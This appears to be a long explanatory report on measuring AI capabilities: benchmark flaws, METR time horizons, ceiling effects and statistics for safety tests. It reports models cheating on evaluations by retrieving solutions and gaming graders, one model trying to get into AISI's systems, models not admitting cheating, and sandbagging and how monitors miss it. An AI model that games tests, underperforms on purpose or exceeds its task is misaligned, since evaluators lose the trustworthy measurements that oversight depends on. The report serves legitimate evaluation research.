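The cheats in this benchmark are known, so it can also measure how many of them an AI monitor misses. Monitors caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Any count of cheating that relies on such a monitor is probably too low, especially for long tasks with many files.

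### Flawed tests as an accidental ceiling

Benchmarks contain impossible tasks by accident too. If a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on five, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 99% must have matched at least four of the wrong answers in the key. Those answers may be common misconceptions, or the model may have been exposed to the key.

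OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to be free of such faults. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct fixes, and others checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention.

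That percentage comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. An honest agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. An agent that scored 90% would have failed only 50 problems, so it must have passed at least 32 of the flawed ones.

An agent can legitimately exceed this ceiling, because it can pass an overly specific test by making the same choice as the original programmer, and for some problems that choice is the obvious one. The true ceiling may also be lower, since the audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3 and the remaining 362 may contain flaws too. However, OpenAI also found signs that problems and solutions had leaked into models' training data, and a model that has memorized the original fix can satisfy a requirement that the description leaves out. Evaluators could look for this by comparing pass rates on the flawed problems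 with those on sound problems of similar difficulty. An agent that hasn't memorized the fixes should do much worse on the flawed problems, and memorization would narrow that difference.

OpenAI encouraged other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the benchmark for similar flaws. Part of the rise may come from agents looking up the answers. The tasks are based on real software changes, so an agent may be able to find the original fix by searching for it.

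The coding-tool company Cursor measured this in *Reward Hacking Is Swamping Model Intelligence Gains* (2026) by running agents in the standard setup and in a stricter one. The table gives the number of percentage points by which the stricter setup lowered each score:

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 9.1 | 14.1 |
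| Composer 2.5 | 7.5 | 20.7 |

Cursor says it does not treat the standard SWE-bench Pro score of its own model, Composer, as reliable. None of the standard scores was impossible. An agent that copies the original fix gets the same result as one that works it out, so the difference shows only in the second measurement.

### What evaluators found by late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed logs from its own tests in late 2025 and distinguished two types of evaluation cheating. These are solution contamination, where the model gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Grader gaming can produce an impossible score if the scale can record one, but contamination usually produces what looks like an ordinary success.

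CAISI, part of NIST, found few cases of contamination. At least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, contained a success due to cheating, as did at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. But an average over many models can hide a problem with one of them. On Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 had taken three solutions from the internet and o3 had taken one. It found no such cases among the nine or more other models tested, so the comparison is slightly unfair to models that worked out the answers themselves.

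To find these cases, CAISI gives several AI reviewers the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the published counts include cases with an average rating of at least 5, according to NIST. NIST found that knowing the intended solution made the reviewers more reliable, presumably because a shortcut is easier to recognize when compared with it. CAISI therefore suggests that benchmark developers share solutions in a standard format, perhaps only on request to keep them out of training data.

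Cheating appears to be much more common on hard tasks. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks in METR's assessment of early 2026, and METR (2026) presents its figure as a minimum. This can't be compared directly with CAISI's percentages, which are shares of all logs, not just successes. Still, about one success in six may be false on the hardest tasks, which matter most for judging what a new model can do.

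*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines attempts to cheat rather than successful cheating. In the tests it covers, a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the test. Answers are marked either right or wrong, so here too the score doesn't show whether a model cheated.

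A setup error had made one of these tests impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage. The case resembles an ImpossibleBench task, except that the model had far more freedom to act, and it suggests that a task with no honest solution is a risk as well as a source of bad data.

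When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a higher rate from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale. The difference may come from the models or the tasks, but even at 72%, a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss more than a quarter of the cases.

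Researchers disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that newer models cheated more, except for GPT models. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar trend, except that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, on which more capable models cheated less, and AISI found no clear trend. A more capable model is better at finding loopholes but needs them less on a task of fixed difficulty. Training also differs between developers, and ImpossibleBench showed that changing only the instructions can cut one model's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Cheating rates from different benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of which model is more inclined to cheat.

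### How to count a cheating run

Before evaluators can decide how to count a run in which the model cheated, they need a definition of cheating. NIST's criterion is whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether it broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. This is sensible for measurement, because an accidental misunderstanding that raises a score makes it just as misleading as a deliberate trick does, but it would be a poor criterion for judging the model's character.

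METR (2026) showed how much can depend on the next step when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
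|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, so the result is too low if it sometimes could have. Counting cheating as success assumes the model would have solved the task honestly.

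Leaving out the runs in which a model cheated makes it look better than it is if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, because it would have failed most of those runs without cheating. For Sol, leaving them out also left no data on several of the long tasks that provide the most information. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead judged Sol's abilities from other OpenAI benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. This applies the high-score check to a whole suite instead of a single run. METR had earlier estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Sol's estimate is about four times that if cheating counts as failure, and at least 100 times that if it counts as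 success.

Cursor's results suggest that a model's real ability often lies between its standard score and the score it would get if every retrieved solution counted as a failure. According to Rogero, an AI auditor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a known solution that the model had retrieved. If the model's standard score was around 80%, those successes made up about 50 points of it, and counting them as failures would have left about 30%. Yet the rerun under a stricter setup lowered the score by only 14.1 points, to about 66%. Unless the auditor was badly wrong or the stricter setup still let many solutions through, the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

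Evaluators can avoid guessing by closing the loophole and running the same tasks again. But they often lack the time to do this before a model's release, and an agent may find another loophole in the second run. Rogero describes a case in which Alibaba's Qwen team blocked agents from using certain GitHub functions, and the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

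## What does a score below chance show?

A model that reliably scores below chance on a multiple-choice test probably has some knowledge of which answers to avoid, since a model that doesn't know the answers should score at about chance. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, can produce such a score. Because sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, a developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

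### Symptom validity testing

Clinical psychologists use the same reasoning to detect malingering (faking or exaggerating a symptom for gain). *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* traces their method, symptom validity testing, to experiments on perception and to work by Pankratz, Fausti and Peed in the mid-1970s. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) describe a common version in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*. A person who claims to remember nothing of an event answers questions about it, each with one right and one wrong option. Someone with genuine memory loss has to guess and gets about half right, while someone who is pretending often picks the wrong option on purpose and gets far fewer right.

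*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a test of a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly asked him which of two small sets of coins was worth more, and he chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't tell and was guessing would get ten wrong in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

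Few cases are that clear, so evaluators need to know how low a score can fall through bad luck. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, use the binomial distribution for this in hearing tests. If each of n questions has a options, the probability that a guesser gets exactly k right is:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × (1/a)^k × (1 − 1/a)^(n − k)

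On 100 questions with four options, guessing gives 25 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. The probability of guessing 17 or fewer right is 3.8%, and the probability of guessing 18 or fewer right is 6.3%. A score of 17 or lower is therefore significantly below chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The test works better with fewer options, because chance is then further from zero:

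| Options per question | Average from guessing, out of 100 | Highest score significantly below chance | Share of answers a model must know and avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 41 | 18% |
| 4 | 25 | 17 | 32% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 60% |

The last column shows how much a model must know for its average score to fall to the threshold, if it avoids every answer it knows and guesses on the rest. With only ten four-option questions, even a score of zero isn't significant, because a guesser gets every one wrong 5.6% of the time.

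Testing many models produces false alarms. If evaluators gave the 100-question test to 100 models that were all guessing, about four would score 17 or lower. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, recommend giving each person several tests, because this revealed more below-chance scores than a single test did in their sample of 1,032 people. Evaluators who give each model several tests should set a stricter threshold for each test.

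### Small models told to underperform

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this method on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, three small language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level test with ten options per question, so chance was 10%. The models answered under four conditions: ordinary instructions, a warning that the test was high-stakes, an instruction to underperform deliberately, and a set of related prompts, one of which told them to pick the answer least likely to be right.

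Under the instruction to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell significantly below chance. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%, so a more lenient threshold would not have changed the result. The table shows two of the four subjects:

| Model | Subject | Ordinary instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Economics | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
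| Qwen | Law | 30.0% | 30.6% | 12.0% |
| Phi | Economics | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Phi | Law | 27.4% | 23.8% | 8.4% |
| Llama | Economics | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama | Law | 26.4% | 15.6% | 15.1% |

Qwen and Phi mostly didn't follow the instruction to underperform, but they scored 2% to 3% when the prompt told them exactly how to avoid right answers. A below-chance score isn't proof of deception, since both models were only following instructions. In psychology, too, validity tests can establish that someone is feigning, but the motive needs a separate assessment, according to *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology*.

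The wording of the prompt may partly explain why no score fell below chance. It also included an instruction to perform like "a much weaker model", which would score at chance or above.

Llama did get worse, but apparently by favouring certain letters: it chose E or F for 58% of the questions. The order of the options in MMLU-Pro might have caused this, so Cacioli (2026) repeated the experiment with the options rotated in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, although every option had moved. It was right 72.1% of the time when the right answer was at E, but only 4.3% when it was at A.

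The figure of 72.1% is good evidence against avoidance. Llama chose E about half the time overall, but more often when E was right, so its knowledge still made it more likely to choose right answers. A model that was avoiding right answers would have chosen E less often when E was right.

A planned check of individual questions was inconclusive. After the rotation, Llama repeated its earlier letter on 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a position rule. It chose the same answer in its new position on 19.7%. The preference for certain letters is therefore a strong tendency, not a fixed rule.

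Both studies were limited to small models that had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and only Llama clearly obeyed the instruction. A larger model might work out the right answer and then avoid it, which would produce the below-chance scores that Cacioli was looking for. It might also aim for a more believable score. Neither study tested models trained to sandbag or models with an incentive to do so.

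### Innocent causes

A fault in the test can also push a score below chance. Steffens and colleagues warn that a very low score on a hearing test may come from a systematic error by the equipment, the examiner or the listener. Tests of language models have at least five comparable problems:

- **Wrong answer key.** A few wrong entries only lower the highest score that an honest model can reach, but an error throughout the key can do much more. If someone shifts every answer by one letter, a model that knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses the rest will score about 5.
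- **Unreadable replies.** A scoring program that expects "C" may mark "The answer is C" as wrong. If this happens to 40% of a guessing model's replies, it will score about 15 instead of 25.
- **Selected questions.** Benchmark designers may keep only questions that existing models fail. A model they used for the selection can score close to zero, even if it was only guessing, because it may give the same answers again.
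- **Tempting wrong options.** Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A model that makes such errors will do worse than guessing if the wrong options include them.
- **Position preference.** If most right answers are at A, a model that prefers E will score below chance without knowing anything.

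Each cause has a check that separates it from deliberate avoidance:

| Cause | Check | If the cause is innocent | If the model is avoiding right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Ask experts to answer a sample of the questions | The experts disagree with the key and often agree with the model | The experts confirm the key |
| Unreadable replies | Score only the readable replies | The score returns to chance or above | The score stays below chance |
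| Selected questions | Use unselected questions from the same source | The score returns to chance or above | The score stays below chance |
| Tempting wrong options | Replace them with arbitrary wrong options | The score returns to chance or above | The score stays below chance |
| Position preference | Shuffle the options | The score returns to chance or above | The score stays below chance |

Leaving out unreadable replies would miss a model that sandbags by giving no usable answer. Cacioli therefore also ran the analysis with refusals counted as wrong answers, and still found no score below chance. If researchers have altered a model's activations, they need to rule out the intervention itself as the cause of a below-chance score, since resample ablation can produce an accuracy of 0%.

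The best way to confirm that a model is avoiding correct answers is to find conditions in which it answers the same questions correctly. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this in its sandbagging test, where the prompt for each data-analysis task warns the model that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its abilities. For each model, the test counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the warning, and it leaves out runs with no answer.

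This comparison doesn't depend on a chance level, so it also works for open-ended questions. But some of the original right answers may have been lucky, so accuracy might fall a little on any repeat. A second run without the warning would measure that drop.

### Aiming for chance

A model that knows 80 of 100 answers can avoid detection by the below-chance test if it gets only about 25 right, the score evaluators would expect from guessing. If it picks every answer at random, no analysis of the answers can distinguish it from a model that knows nothing, because its knowledge has had no effect on them.

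People already use this strategy. Orthey and colleagues report that in earlier studies, about 40% of people asked to feign a problem chose wrong answers, while 45% to 50% mixed right and wrong answers to land near chance. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* notes that people can learn how the tests work from their lawyers or the internet. A language model's training data may also include descriptions of the tests.

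But people are not very good at imitating chance. When they try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Orthey and colleagues asked volunteers to fake red-green colour blindness over 100 trials and analysed the 73 who aimed for a chance-level score. In the standard version of the test, the total score didn't distinguish them from simulated guessers. The number of switches worked somewhat better. Someone using it to compare one volunteer with one simulated guesser would pick out the volunteer 69% of the time.

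In another version, the coloured squares varied in transparency, so some trials looked harder than others. The answers of 10 of the 36 volunteers depended significantly on the transparency, compared with 5% of simulated guessers.

Counting switches is unlikely to work when a model gets each question in a separate conversation, as in Cacioli's experiments. The model has no record of its earlier answers, so it can't switch too often in an effort to look random.

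Language models can also aim for a particular score. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that developers can prompt or train models to do badly on selected tests, such as those of dangerous knowledge, while keeping their general performance. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, told Llama-3-8B to get at most a certain percentage of answers right, and its accuracy changed with the number in the prompt. In another prompt, they asked for about three quarters of the answers to be wrong, which is the error rate expected from random guessing among four options.

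### Noise that raises a score

Tice and colleagues look for a different anomaly. They add random noise to a model's parameters, also called weights, and test it again at many noise levels. Noise should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, so the score rises. They measure this with a ratio:

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

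Average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. An honest model's ratio can exceed 1 because it uses the best of many noisy results, some of which are good by chance.

The ratio of 10.3 came from Phi-3-medium on school science questions. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model's starting accuracy must have been below 10%, although chance on four options is 25%. Its prompt told it to answer incorrectly, so it may really have been avoiding the correct answers, but unreadable replies could also have lowered the starting score. The low starting score also inflates the ratio. A rise from 9% to 90% gives a ratio of 10, while a rise from 45% to 90% gives only 2.

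Noise injection can reveal sandbagging on tests that have no chance level. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, read a developer's note before solving school maths problems. According to the note, a model that scored above 5% on arithmetic would lose its knowledge of the subject. Although prompted to do its best, the model solved only 20 of 30 problems. Two versions with injected noise solved all 30. But the underperformance disappeared when Tice and colleagues removed a phrase about monitoring from the prompt.

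### Detection in larger models

A model that sandbags on only some questions may leave an odd pattern, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used results from up to 192 models to estimate which answers to expect from a model of a given ability. They then prompted models to change their behaviour during a test and looked for unlikely patterns, using a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

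This caught at least 80% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour only on one category of questions or after a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those in which it changed its behaviour throughout. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% for both kinds. However, the test measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and the prompts told them to be as cautious as possible, so this "sandbagging" made them look safer. The results may not carry over to knowledge questions.

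*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test on 70-billion-parameter models. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify these without knowing how the first team had trained each one. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model, so their scores looked believable. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly, and two after it was allowed to train them.

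After the contest, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise. It showed promise, but they found no strong evidence that the second team would have won by using it. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, so this was an easier test than a blind one.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports some success with the two sandbagging models from this work. The researchers trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. With the add-on, 33.0% of the sandbagging models' responses mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for models with other kinds of bad behaviour. The difference is useful over many responses, but a single mention is weak evidence of sandbagging.

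In the study by Taylor and colleagues, training on one correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for detecting sandbagging. It may also work less well on models that sandbag for reasons of their own, because underperformance that depends on a password, as in this study, may be easier to undo.

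## What is lost when scores reach the end of their scale?

A test can miss some of a model's ability even when the model does its best rather than sandbagging, which means deliberately concealing its ability. Saturation at the top of a scale is called a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, two models that fail every question both score 0, even if one came close to succeeding. Evaluators who cap scores at 1 and developers who limit the size of a reward deliberately build a ceiling into the scale.

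METR's measurements of time horizons have a ceiling because METR has too few hard tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time, which could in principle be a year or a century. But METR can estimate it only from the tasks it has, and in 2026 the best models began to solve most of them.

### How METR fits the curve

The length of a task is the time it takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, paid professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

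p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the task's length and h is the time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of β.

The fitting program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Suppose β is 1 and the model fails a 4-hour task. That failure would have had a probability of 80% if the model's horizon were 1 hour, but only 25% if it were 12 hours. Every failure is therefore evidence for a shorter horizon, and every success is evidence for a longer one.

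### Why the upper limit disappears

When a model stops failing, nothing holds the estimate down. Suppose a suite has only ten tasks, each 8 hours long, and the slope is known to be 1. The exact binomial method then gives these intervals:

| Tasks solved | Best estimate of the horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.6 hours |
| 5 | 8 hours | 1.8 to 35 hours |
| 9 | 72 hours | 10 to 3,200 hours |
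| 10 | No finite value | 18 hours or more |

When a model solves all ten tasks, its results set a lower limit on its horizon but no upper limit, because a longer horizon always fits the results better than a shorter one. If it solves none, the horizon has an upper limit of 3.6 hours but could be as short as seconds.

Running the same tasks more often would not help much. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's estimated horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

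METR's intervals account for this because they come from a bootstrap that redraws the tasks and refits the curve each time. If a model fails only one of the five longest tasks, a simple redraw of those five will omit that task about a third of the time, and the estimated horizon can then be much higher.

### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR tried to stay ahead of the models by enlarging its suite. METR went from 170 tasks to 228 and from 14 tasks of at least 8 hours to 31. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper limit of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement didn't last, as the estimates from the larger suite show:

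| Model | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit / estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | Not meaningful |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) advises against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, although Cotra works at METR. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, which left few tasks for measuring the limit of its ability.

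In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6, but its interval lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, with an upper limit of 55 hours compared with 66. A handful of tasks determine both upper limits, so this difference is not evidence that Mythos Preview has the lower maximum ability.

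The overlapping intervals also make the two models look harder to tell apart than they are. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise both estimates. METR notes that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but not precise enough to make a 10% lead meaningful.

### How modelling choices move the result

With so few failures on long tasks, the estimate also depends more on the shape of the curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and then tested other reasonable choices. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the end of the suite:

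| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks and the correction | 5.3 hours |

The second row is the oddest, because METR improved the model's record, yet its horizon fell. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, on which a steep curve predicts near-certain success. The fit flattens the curve to accommodate these failures, which makes it fall more slowly through the long tasks and reach 50% at a longer task length. METR had no tasks over 30 hours that could have corrected this.

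Removing the short failures allowed a steeper curve. The horizon for 80% reliability, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β), nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, while the 50% horizon fell. These changes imply that the slope, β, rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9. METR also tried giving all models the same slope. This version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and it also gave Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon of a little over 8 hours.

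A few RE-Bench tasks account for most of the gap between 7.2 and 12 hours in the third row. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR has published about 15% of its suite, including these five tasks, so leaked answers are one possible explanation. However, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of this type.

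The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of at least 8 hours and relied on estimates for the rest. In METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data are often extreme partly because of error. METR's correction extrapolates from the effect of adding more noise, so the 7.6-hour figure is only a rough indication.

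Most of METR's alternatives lowered the horizon of recent models, but at least one reasonable change raises it. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also considered the failed attempts, which suggest that the tasks take longer than the successful times imply. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The growth rate of horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task were twice as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But an error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the rate. ErnestScribbler could not test one such possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

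### METR's new tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

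Comparing the new results with those from May would measure progress poorly, because the tasks changed along with the models. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models hadn't changed. Using different tasks also makes it hard to judge which of Cotra's forecasts was closer. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it.

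Work whose success no program can check remains hard to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks still leave room for improvement, so they have no ceiling effect yet. But people have to judge the results, and experts may disagree. A result such as "none useful" is also close to the floor, so it can't separate a model whose evaluations were nearly useful from one whose evaluations were hopeless.

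Adding longer tasks may not extend the scale indefinitely either. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them separately. Cotra argues that most software projects that take months are partly like this, since teams can divide them into pieces. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would no longer be much of a guide to what it can't do. She doubts that dividing projects up will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

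### Tests that find no failures

In many safety tests, evaluators count harmful answers, so the best possible result is zero. Like a perfect exam score, zero is at the end of the scale, and it is consistent with a range of failure rates.

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the probability that it gets through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

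(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a safety test of 300 prompts with no failures, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. The evaluators can't rule out that the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100. At that rate, a million such prompts would produce 10,000 harmful answers.

| Prompts without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
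|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A model that fails on one prompt in 200 has a 22% chance of passing all 300 prompts in the test. The test is also bad at ranking safe models. If a second model fails once, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.6%, so either model could be the safer one.

The limit of 1% is optimistic unless three conditions hold. First, the prompts must be independent. If evaluators write 30 versions of each of ten requests, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request, they effectively have only ten trials and the limit is 26%. Second, the scorer must detect the failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. Missing half is realistic, since AI monitors in ImpossibleBench caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on complex coding tasks. Third, the prompts must resemble the ones the model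 will receive. People who want a harmful answer will look for prompts that work, and testing ordinary prompts, however many, can't set a limit on how often those prompts succeed.

The same arithmetic explains why METR doesn't report time horizons for 99% reliability. To show that a model fails less than 1% of the time on tasks of a given length, evaluators need about 300 tasks of that length, even if the model solves them all. METR gives the same number and adds that the tasks would have to be very diverse, so that they include the kinds the model might fail.

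The tasks would also need to have almost no faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, so METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

### Saturated tests and danger thresholds

Developers use capability tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. A low score is useful evidence, because a model that fails easy tasks while performing at its full ability probably can't do harder ones. But if even the hardest tasks on the test fall below the danger threshold, developers can't tell from a perfect score whether the model has reached that threshold.

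Suppose a developer treats a time horizon of 40 hours as dangerous. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ended at 12 hours, so the developer could have concluded that the model was below the threshold. The interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, so although the best estimate for the model was only 12 hours, the same test could not show whether it was above or below the threshold.

The effect of a saturated test depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the rule is to add safeguards unless the test shows that a model is below the threshold, a saturated test leads to more safeguards, perhaps unnecessarily. If the rule is to release a model unless the test shows that it is above the threshold, a saturated test leads to release, and a test whose hardest task lies well below the threshold might never stop any model, however capable.

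One way to avoid the ceiling is to define the threshold by something other than a test score. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

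No model can saturate this measure by passing every test, but outsiders can't easily check it. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, though it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

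According to Newsroom America, the assessment found that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. Readers could repeat the measurement if it were a score on a public test, but here they have to weigh three interpretations of mostly secret evidence.

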